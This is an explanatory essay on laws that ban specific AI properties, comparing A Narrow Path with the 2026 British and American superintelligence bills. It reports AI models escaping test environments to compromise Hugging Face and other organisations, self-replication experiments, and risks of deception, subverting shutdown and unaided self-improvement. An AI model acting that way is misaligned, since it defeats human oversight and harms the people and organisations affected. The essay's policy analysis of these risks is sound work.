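# Banning Specific Dangerous Properties of AI Systems Instead of Capability Levels

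## What it means to ban a property of an AI system

A property ban is a rule that forbids a specific feature or use of an AI system, regardless of the system's general ability. For example, a government could forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, escape the computing environment meant to contain them, or operate without human oversight, while leaving other AI development lawful. The best-known statement of the idea is *A Narrow Path*, a plan the non-profit ControlAI published in October 2024. ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains.

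In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would make parts of the idea law. Their prospects are modest. The American proposal, which has versions in both chambers of Congress, was still in committee in November 2026, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The British one is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

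The proposals are mainly about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Developers train a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs match examples or score well on tasks. They don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, so they have to test the model to learn what it can do. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. A bare model only turns an input into an output. It becomes an AI agent when developers surround it with software that lets it act, which *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes as a set of tools, a way of thinking through a task and standing instructions. This software matters for any ban because a model that can do no harm as a text generator may be able to break into a computer once it has a command line and a network connection.

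Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. A company can automate much of its research without creating such a loop, so a law that treats the two as the same will forbid either too much or too little.

### Three places to draw the line

A law can restrict AI systems based on what goes into them, how capable they are overall, or whether they have a particular property.

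Limits on inputs usually apply to compute. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an agreement under which states would prohibit any system that took more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) to develop. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on numbers with decimal places. A chip performing a thousand trillion per second would take about 32 years to reach the cap, and a thousand such chips would take about twelve days. Developers could still build systems using between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP if they showed that they had safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

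Such a rule is attractive because a developer can work out the count before training begins. But the count is only a proxy for danger, as Miotti's draft acknowledges. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, so the draft provides for a review at least once a year, with the expectation that dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

A general-capability limit restricts the ability itself. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, by Senator Bernie Sanders (an independent from Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (a Democrat from Texas), proposes prohibiting any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This limit is closer to what people fear than a count of operations, but it is much harder to apply because somebody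 has to decide which tasks count, how many make a broad range and whose performance represents human performance. A developer who wants to comply must also predict, before training, how capable the finished system will be.

The clearest example of a property ban is the temporary ban on "recursive AI" that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned as part of a wider bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The ban targets one thing that AI might do, and it would not cover a system that doesn't do it, however large or capable the system is.

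Choosing between these lines involves a trade-off between precision and relevance to the risk. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants disagreed about whether "red lines" for autonomous research would work at all. Both supporters and opponents said that the more precisely someone defines a threshold, for instance as a score on a particular test, the less closely it tracks the risk. A phrase such as "autonomous self-improvement" stays close to the risk but is hard to measure, because building any AI system involves some automatic optimisation of code. One former researcher at a leading laboratory called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That description fits a compute cap well, but it fits a property ban only if the drafters can find wording that leaves little to argue about.

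In practice, drafters combine bans on capability levels, compute thresholds and bans on specific properties. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced, contains all three. It would prohibit human-level general ability, pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, as The Standard reports, and outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics. *A Narrow Path* is also a mixture, although summaries often present it as a list of forbidden properties. It sets conditions on self-improvement, breakout and unpredictable systems, and it would keep AI from reaching a superhuman level at general tasks. Under that plan, a company or state would therefore lose the most capable general systems as well as the forbidden properties.

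The mixture reflects how the idea developed. *Taking control* (October 2023) relied on compute thresholds. It would have banned work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) above one threshold, except by a single multinational consortium, regulated it above a lower one, and left everything below that alone. Miotti's treaty of the same year added a flat ban on human-level AI. Specific properties became prominent in 2024, in *A Narrow Path* and the red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing, and again in the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) supplied a rationale by defining AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which implies that developers could leave out one of the three and still build useful systems. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* then turned the approach into a programme for legislators, with bans on "precursors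 such as automated AI research and hacking". ControlAI also drafted the British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026.

### Ability, act and practice

A property ban can forbid an ability (what a system could do), an act (what it does), or a practice (what its developer does with it). A drafter can address the same worry with any of these bans, as the following illustrative wordings show.

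| Form of ban | Breakout | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Nobody may build a system that could get out of its test environment. | Nobody may build a system that could carry out AI research by itself. |
| Act | No system may get out of its test environment. | No system may design or train a successor. |
| Practice | No developer may test hacking skills on a machine with an internet connection. | No developer may hand its research over to AI systems. |

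Enforcing a ban on the ability to break out requires evaluations, which are tests of what a system can or will do. Their results depend heavily on how the testers set them up, as work on self-replication shows. In self-replication, an AI system makes a running copy of itself without human help. According to *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, leading companies reported during 2024 that their systems could not replicate themselves, or even complete a few of the key steps. The paper itself reported in December of that year that existing systems had already done it. The results differ partly because the tests did. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) explains that earlier testers had usually split the process into subtasks and scored each one, whereas the newer experiments required an agent to carry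 out the whole process alone. A law against an ability would have to specify which kind of test counts. Even then, one success proves that the ability exists, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave the system the wrong tools or too little time.

The evidence for violations of a ban on the act of breaking out is a record of events, such as system logs, network traffic or a complaint from the victim of the intrusion. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes two incidents from 2026 that illustrate this kind of evidence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped the controlled environments where it was testing their hacking skills and had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic, another developer, to review its own tests, and it found that its models had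 reached the internet and compromised three organisations.

The Anthropic case exposes two weaknesses of a ban on acts. The company learned of the intrusions only because it went looking, so a developer that kept poor records or chose not to look might never have had anything to report. It is also unclear whether the intrusions counted as a breakout. According to Anthropic, the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests, and the models made no deliberate attempt to escape. If breakout means getting past a technical limit, a court would have to decide whether one existed. A more basic drawback is that the ban takes effect only after the event, which does little good if nobody can recover from it.

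International statements have tended to combine these forms. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* quotes the text from the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, which refers to a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" and, in the same sentence, to replication "conducted without explicit human approval or permission". Capability is established by testing what a system can do, propensity by testing what it tends to do, and permission by checking the developer's paperwork. A diplomatic statement can leave the three combined, but a prosecutor would need them separated.

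Automated AI research shows why a drafter might prefer to ban a practice. The evidence then lies inside the company: who chose the experiments, who wrote the code, and which models could use which computers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar rule in November 2026, though it would delay the practice rather than ban it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. The model itself would be lawful throughout, and only this use of it would be delayed.

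The American bill addresses the same subject by banning an ability. The first of its six precursor characteristics is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article hostile to the bill, observes that the sponsors' own press release credits today's models with the ability to "automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The argument is fair, but it relies on a press release, and a court might decide that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, which would exempt a model that does only parts. Banning the practice instead would avoid the dispute, since a hospital could keep using a model even if its developer were forbidden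 to use it for AI research. However, the ability would still exist, available to anyone who stole the model or ignored the rule.

A politician's slogan does not show which form of ban they have in mind. In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" (for recursive self-improvement) and spoke of a "skinny bill" on that subject alone. Reason reports that when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred back to the broader bill, which uses the term once and does not define it.

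### The objection about rivals

Anyone who proposes such a ban has to answer the objection that rivals will build autonomous AI anyway. AI systems that work without waiting for people are useful to companies and armies, the argument goes, and a rival that wants those advantages will not give them up because somebody else has. A country that bans these systems at home would therefore only hand its rivals the lead, without stopping the systems from being built.

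Amodei (2026) holds a version of this view even while arguing for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* assumes that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and it rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This reasoning is about stopping or pausing AI development in general, and whether it applies to a ban on one property depends on how much of the lead comes from that property.

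Giving up automated research may set a developer back a great deal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate covers only one company, but if it is roughly right, a developer that gave up automated research while its competitors kept it would fall behind quickly.

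Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, replies that superintelligence threatens every country no matter where it is built, so a lead in building it is not worth having. He would combine an American ban with efforts to prevent and deter development abroad, starting with bilateral agreements. His argument is strong for systems that their own makers cannot control, but weaker for the other systems that property bans would cover, because these may fall well short of superintelligence and a rival might control them well enough to profit from them.

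Advocates of property bans therefore need two further claims. The first is that rival states would give up less under such a ban than under a general limit, because they would keep the rest of their AI industries. Miotti promises that under ControlAI's draft bill AI development "for defence and competitiveness continues". The second is that compliance with a specific ban is easier to check.

Neither claim has been tested yet. A single property is probably easier to test for than superiority across most human tasks. But a compute limit may well be easier to check than a ban on a property, since inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, while no one can tell from outside a building what the models in it can do. ControlAI would deal with this difficulty by making companies demonstrate, before they run an AI system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. This makes companies responsible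 for producing the proof, but leaves open what would count as proof and why a foreign government should believe it.

The two claims may also conflict. A rival gives up the least under a ban on a practice, because it keeps its models and only stops using them in one way, but the evidence of whether it has complied is in its own laboratories. If an ability is banned instead, an inspector with access to the model has something definite to test, but the rival has to give up the model.

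## How A Narrow Path and the bills of 2026 write the bans

The wording of a ban determines what a regulator or prosecutor would have to prove, and how early they could act. *A Narrow Path*, the British bill and the American bill differ on both points.

### The four conditions in *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* assumes that AI could cause human extinction. It proposes a plan to solve that problem for at least twenty years and leave a stable world, in which states have coordinated their response instead of having one imposed on them. In the first of three phases, countries pass laws and create institutions that stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the twenty years. In the second, they build international bodies so that these measures survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers. In the third, scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer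 AI systems that are safe by design.

The bans belong to the first phase, which sets four conditions:

1. No AI system improves other AI systems.
2. No AI system is capable of breaking out of its environment.
3. No AI system is unbounded, so developers must be able to say reliably in advance what a system will and will not do.
4. No AI system can reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

A developer can meet the first condition by not using AI systems in a certain way. The second concerns what a system could do, so it has all the difficulties of testing for an ability. The third depends on what the developer knows, and would rule out a system that its makers do not understand, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous. This is a severe demand on today's developers, who find out what their models can do by testing them after training. The fourth limits general capability. It covers a case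 that the other conditions do not, because human researchers might build a superhuman system without help from AI.

As soon as the plan appeared, one critic argued that the first condition was not worth including, though most of the others were reasonable. The critic thought this condition would prevent few dangers that the rest of the plan did not already address, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful.

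ControlAI answered that the policy behind the condition is narrower than it sounds. It applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. ControlAI said that this left most harmless software alone and affected only a very small part of all AI activity. A reader then asked whether the definition would cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since optimisation produces the numbers these systems run on. If so, the reader added, the policy was still onerous.

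The reader is right that every frontier model is a found system. The definition exempts ordinary handwritten software, which few people wanted to ban. But a wide definition matters less if the rule is narrow. A company could keep selling a chatbot under the first condition as long as nobody used it to improve AI systems. The burden would fall mainly on AI developers, and METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's progress suggests that it would be large.

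Other readers questioned whether the plan could last twenty years. It relies on regulating and monitoring large data centres, and one reader objected that this does not easily stop people from improving algorithms. The objection grows stronger as developers need fewer chips, because fewer chips are easier to hide. The plan also provides for shutting systems down, but the AI developer or the company that supplies the computing power might hesitate to order a shutdown because it would be expensive for them. Another reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it shut systems down needlessly, then concluded that the plan's hardware controls were probably meant to do something similar.

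### Why a ban on an outcome comes too late

Drafters can also define a banned system by the outcome they fear, for instance as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay from September 2025, argues that such a definition is useless in law because nobody can establish a violation until the outcome has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce the ban. It argues that the law should instead forbid the features that make the outcome possible.

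The essay gives examples of laws that already work this way. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen the data. American export law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. A third example, European product liability, fits less well because it applies only once a defect has caused damage, though the manufacturer can then be liable even if it took every care.

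The lawyer also rejects the argument that vague definitions are harmless because courts deal with them all the time. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a terrible wrong, but society survives the mistake, and the threat of prison discourages people from coming close to breaking the law. Companies that face only fines behave differently. Multinationals follow the letter of tax law while avoiding much of the tax that legislators meant them to pay, and the lawyer expects AI companies to treat a vague ban the same way. The essay cites as a warning the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems but not from building them, and which relies mainly on fines.

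The essay's model is nuclear arms control, where the rules refer to measurable things such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. It suggests, purely as illustrations, similar thresholds for an AI system's ability to replicate, acquire resources or deceive. The argument is weakest here, because deception has no unit comparable to mass, and the researchers interviewed about red lines warned that a more exact threshold tends to track the danger less closely. The lawyer's main point still holds that a ban has to apply before the harm, with penalties too heavy for a company to treat as a business expense.

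*A Narrow Path* meets the requirement on timing because its four conditions describe systems and their uses, so a regulator could apply them before anyone was harmed. Its boundaries are less satisfactory. Whether a model is a found system is a factual question that is easy to answer, but lawyers could argue for years about what counts as a superhuman level at general tasks.

### The British draft: superintelligence and its precursors

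ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a 42-clause draft that was available by May 2026, four months before Alex Sobel presented the bill to Parliament. Parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

Clause 3 defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not depend on intelligence in the usual sense. A system could outperform every living scientist without qualifying, while one that was good only at hacking would qualify if it could disable the army.

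This is close to a definition by outcome. The word "can" means that a court could in principle convict a developer before the system had done anything, so the strict form of the lawyer's objection doesn't apply. But the prosecution would have to prove that the system was able to defeat the British authorities, and only the defeat itself would prove that conclusively. An earlier amendment of Sobel's has the same problem. It defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", as quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

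The drafters dealt with the problem by adding precursors, which are resources, skills and research aims that they treat as steps towards superintelligence. The draft lists the most important precursors and leaves the details to regulations, which are rules the Home Secretary would make under the Act.

A precursor resource is a measurable and essential input, and the Home Secretary must specify compute as one, though the draft sets no cap on it. The largest suppliers of AI computing power would have to record who their customers are, how much each receives and, as far as the supplier knows, what they use it for. Every supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using the resource to break the law.

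A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft lists four, and each counts only if the system can exercise it "independently":

- **Cyberattack:** gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and networks.
- **Manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into acts that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public. The draft excludes opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression.
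- **Acquiring money:** obtaining or controlling enough funds, credit or revenue to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- **High-risk technology:** designing, making, modifying or procuring technologies that seriously threaten public safety or national security. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are on the list, and so are vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm.

Some of these skills have ordinary business uses. An AI agent that could run a profitable company by itself might well have the third skill, and one that could design a car might have the fourth. A property ban is supposed to leave most AI development alone, but one that covers this whole list might not.

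The draft also has surprising gaps. Out-Law reports that Sobel told Parliament superintelligent AI would be capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". He had made the same three predictions in PoliticsHome. The draft's rules on AI research cover self-improvement, but the four skills don't include self-replication or resistance to shutdown. The Home Secretary could add them with Parliament's approval.

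### What "independently" and "material autonomy" mean

Under clause 5, a system has a skill independently if it can use the skill with only nominal human involvement, or while people only supply resources and access or carry out the system's directions. The test is what the system can do, so a company could not avoid it by promising always to keep an employee in charge.

The words about carrying out directions matter most for weapons. If an untrained person follows a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen, the chatbot may still count as having the skill independently because it directs each step, even though the person does all the physical work. The case would be different if an experienced biologist made the important decisions and used the same chatbot as an assistant. The draft may therefore cover help for novices but miss help for experts, who might do more harm with it.

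The third group of precursors, accelerants, consists of research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary must specify automated AI research and development as an accelerant. The draft defines this as the aim of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research to a substantial extent. Its examples include choosing hypotheses, generating training data, managing whole research projects and designing chips.

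An AI system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, agenda, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved these before each material stage. A company could therefore let an AI system write code, run experiments and propose the next step, as long as a person approved its plan before each stage.

The test in clause 5 disregards nominal or perfunctory human involvement, but the test in clause 6 requires only that a person gave approval, even if that person didn't understand the plan or spend any time on it. An employee who approved a hundred machine-written research plans in one morning might keep the operation lawful. A court might read a requirement of genuine approval into clause 6, but a defence lawyer would point out that the drafters included the stricter standard only in clause 5.

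### Offences and penalties in the British draft

ControlAI's draft restricts improving a system's precursor skills but does not forbid a system from having them. A company could keep selling a model that can already break into computers, unless the Home Secretary intervened, but it would risk prosecution for making the model better at it. This approach avoids the complaint from critics of the American bill that it would criminalise systems already in use.

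However, the draft leaves the starting point for measuring improvement unclear. An improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluations would see it as a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. A new model starts training with no skill, so it would show a large increase even if it ended up far behind the market leaders. The definition also formally applies only to clause 13, although clauses 7 and 8, which determine who could face life imprisonment, use the same phrase.

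Clause 7 creates the main offence, which a person can commit in two ways. The first is to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or make its development easier. Activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill, or to automate AI research in the forbidden way, count as making it easier. The prosecution could therefore rely on evidence that engineers had set out to make a model much better at hacking, without having to show that a superintelligent system existed or that anyone wanted to build one.

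Under the clause, the engineers could not excuse their work by saying that they wanted to produce benefits, that they followed a voluntary safety code or that the work was a side project of other research. This creates a problem for people who work on defence and testing. A security company that trains a model to find weaknesses before criminals do is improving the skill on purpose. An evaluator who gives a model better tools to find out how dangerous it could become may be doing the same.

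The second way is through recklessness, which covers developers who never aimed at a forbidden skill. Suppose a company trains a general model to write better software and later finds that it has also become much better at breaking into computers. Under Clause 8, this result creates a presumption that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping someone else develop it. The prosecution must then show that the company failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

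A relevant breach of the Home Secretary's regulations on precautions is enough to establish that a company was reckless, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The regulations must cover how companies filter training data, what behaviour training rewards, and how companies manage abilities that carry over into a precursor skill. The draft leaves the technical question of whether such measures work to the minister. Following the regulations would help a company but would not guarantee an acquittal, because the court must also consider whether the company could have foreseen the danger and whether it ignored warnings or test results.

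An individual can face life imprisonment. A company can face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a further daily fine if the offence continues. After a conviction, the court must confiscate the models, data, code and hardware relevant to the offence and normally order their destruction. Clause 14 makes intentionally pursuing automated AI research a separate offence with the same penalties. Failing to take the required precautions leads only to a fine.

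Employees could be liable as well as companies. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an offence would be guilty of it, unless they can show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Home Secretary would also have to create schemes that protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents.

By the lawyer's standard, these clauses are much stronger than the definition of superintelligence they rest on. They apply before any harm, they cover development as well as sale, and a company could hardly treat the penalties as a business expense. As with the European rule on data security, a developer can break the duty to take precautions even if nothing goes wrong. The clauses are weak on precision, because the lawyer wanted a threshold comparable to kilograms of plutonium and the draft relies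 on an expert's opinion about whether an increase is meaningful. Regulations could add test scores, but under clause 13 these would be evidence, not conclusive proof.

The draft also gives the government powers that do not depend on a conviction. Inspectors could test a system without letting the company watch or keep a copy of the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. If a precursor skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had not broken any rule.

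Two clauses in the draft bind the Crown, so the prohibitions and the rules on precursors apply to the government. An Act of Parliament normally binds the Crown only if its wording shows that it should. Under these clauses, British ministries, armed forces and intelligence services could not run the projects that companies had to give up. But the part of the draft that contains the penalties and inspection powers has no such clause, so it is uncertain how anyone would enforce the ban against a secret government programme.

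Under the draft's ban, a person commits an offence only if a substantial part of the technical, computing, operational or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. Renting chips abroad would not protect a company whose researchers and managers worked in London, but moving the whole project abroad would. To address development elsewhere, the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, arrange a ministerial meeting every six months and prepare plans in case somebody develops superintelligence in another country.

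Some cross-references in the text are wrong and need repair. Clause 20 attaches the fine for ignoring precautions to clause 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review the evidence for those precautions. The offence is in clause 13(9). The definition of material autonomy refers to its own subsection when it should refer to the previous one. A court would probably see what the drafters meant, but a statute that carries life sentences should not depend on a court to read past its errors.

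### The bill in Parliament

Sobel presented the bill on 8 September 2026. The definition of superintelligence that Out-Law quotes from it differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The bill and the draft also share their main features: restrictions on precursors, criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and a duty to seek an international ban.

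The government declined to support the bill on the day it was presented. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members of Parliament often propose bills without government backing to raise awareness of an issue. The draft may be useful for longer as a model, since a narrower law could adopt its clauses on precursors without the ban on superintelligence.

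### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives 3 September, but that was the date of the announcement. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, issued that day, calls the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

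The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence between the two dates. They replaced "match or exceed" with "exceeds", so a system that only equalled people would no longer meet this part of the definition. They also replaced "a broad range of domains or tasks" with "most domains", which is a little more definite but still leaves unclear which domains count.

The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. As with the British definition, this part could apply in advance because it describes an ability, but nobody can safely demonstrate that a system has that ability. The first part of the definition is easier to apply early because a tester can compare a system with people on ordinary tasks.

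Like the British drafters, Sanders and Casar added a list of more specific dangers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. The capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research is also on the list. According to the sponsors' press release, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of "dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

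| Property | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Bans pursuing it if the AI acts with material autonomy | Bans systems with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate it |
| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Restricts improving a system's ability to develop them independently | Bans systems with the capacity to help design them |
| Deception | Restricts improving it where it leads people to cause serious harm | Bans systems with the capacity to deceive humans |
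| Hacking | Restricts improving a system's ability to do it independently | The new department supervises its removal |
| Subverting shutdown | Not one of the four skills | The new department supervises its removal |
| Self-modification | No separate rule, but may count as automated AI research | Bans systems with the capacity to modify their own functions |

The American bans are broader because they apply to any system that has the property, regardless of who is directing it or what it could do before. This makes them better suited to weapons, since a system that helps an expert violates them as much as one that guides a novice. The same breadth makes them very hard to apply to deception, because any model that can write a convincing story can also write a convincing lie. Read literally, they would outlaw every capable language model. The British wording avoids this by linking manipulation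 to seriously harmful acts.

Casar describes the research ban more narrowly than the bill does. In the press release he says it targets the capacity for AI "to develop new AI instead of humans", and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told journalists the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement. Both descriptions suggest AI replacing human researchers, but a ban on systems that "greatly accelerate" research would also cover a programming assistant that made human researchers much faster while leaving them in charge. The British test would allow that assistant if a person set the aims and methods in advance.

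The status of the remaining dangers is less clear. On 3 September, Sanders's office said the bill would ban the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the same date, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead had the new agency supervise the removal of that ability, as does the release of 23 September. A ban would make the whole system unlawful, while a removal rule would let the developer keep the system once the ability is gone. It is also unclear whether the bill would ban self-modification. Roll Call lists it among the banned characteristics, but Stan describes it as a warning sign for the department to watch for.

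Individuals who violate the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", according to the release. These penalties are as serious as the British ones and address the lawyer's worry about fines equally well. They also make vague wording more dangerous, since a developer could lose the whole company over the meaning of "greatly accelerate".

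The bill's poor prospects have more to do with politics than with its wording. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would only encourage superintelligence. Some sympathetic groups also had reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that his organisation wanted "a more measured approach".

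The pause on advanced AI comes closest to the kind of line the lawyer asked for. It would start at once for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and end when the new department had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system publicly. Officials could enforce the pause without deciding whether a system was deceptive, superhuman or capable of AI research, because the pause is a compute limit. The lawyer predicts that policymakers will choose this blunt measure when nobody has given them a workable definition of the danger itself.

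## Banning AI systems that improve AI systems

*A Narrow Path*, the British bill and the American bill set different limits on using AI to build better AI. All three respond to the fear of a feedback loop. A company would train a model that is good at programming and use it for part of its research, so the next model would arrive sooner. That model would take over more of the work, and its successor would arrive sooner still. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares this to tracing someone's ancestors by asking who their parents were, then who the parents' parents were, and so on.

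Zittrain adds that each new system might also help decide what counts as "better". Systems a few generations later could then be very different from the one people built. He thinks this also shows how hard it would be to start such a loop.

### Why the speed of the loop matters

An invented example shows how the loop could accelerate. Suppose a company takes twelve months to build its first model, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. The second model takes eight months, the third a little over five and the fourth about three and a half. The total would stay under 36 months however many generations the company built.

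These figures assume that every improvement takes the same amount of work. If each one took one and a half times as much work as the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and every model would take twelve months. If the difficulty grew faster, progress would slow despite the automation. An "intelligence explosion" is a version of the loop that sustains itself without people. Much of the disagreement about whether one is possible is about whether the ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the next step.

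The automated part of the workforce could grow quickly. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the leading laboratories would go from thousands of workers to the equivalent of hundreds of thousands within a year or two, most of them AI systems. But Anthropic's own staff argued in June that chips, power grids and network bandwidth may now limit progress more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Some jobs are also hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

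The loop could be dangerous long before it reached such limits, because checking a model takes time. If safety tests take two months, that is a sixth of the time it takes to build the first model in the example, but more than half of the time it takes to build the fourth. A company in a race would be tempted to shorten the tests, or to let the new model start work on its successor before the results came in. Rodriguez describes the same problem in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where each round leaves less time to establish that a model is safe before it helps to build the next.

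Models that build other models could also pass on their faults. One such fault is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's warning that misalignment, which is rare in today's models, could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. Banning this property would therefore preserve the time people have to find a fault before it spreads.

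### From code completion to a successor built unaided

AI can take part in AI research to very different degrees. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) and *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (@IT, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, each divide the range into three stages. The table below combines their stages and splits the earliest one in two, because completing a line of code is very different from writing a whole program.

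| Stage | What AI systems do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Complete lines of code, find mistakes and summarise results | Do the research |
| Delegated tasks | Write whole programs and run experiments | Set each task and decide what to do with the result |
| Automated research cycles | Propose ideas, test them and choose the next experiment | Set the problem and the measure of success |
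| Unaided succession | Set the research agenda, then design and train the next model | Nothing essential |

Anthropic has published an example of an automated research cycle. According to @IT, nine copies of its model Claude worked for five days on a problem in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the copies designed the individual experiments. The copies did not redesign a frontier model, so the experiment was well short of an AI system developing its successor without human help.

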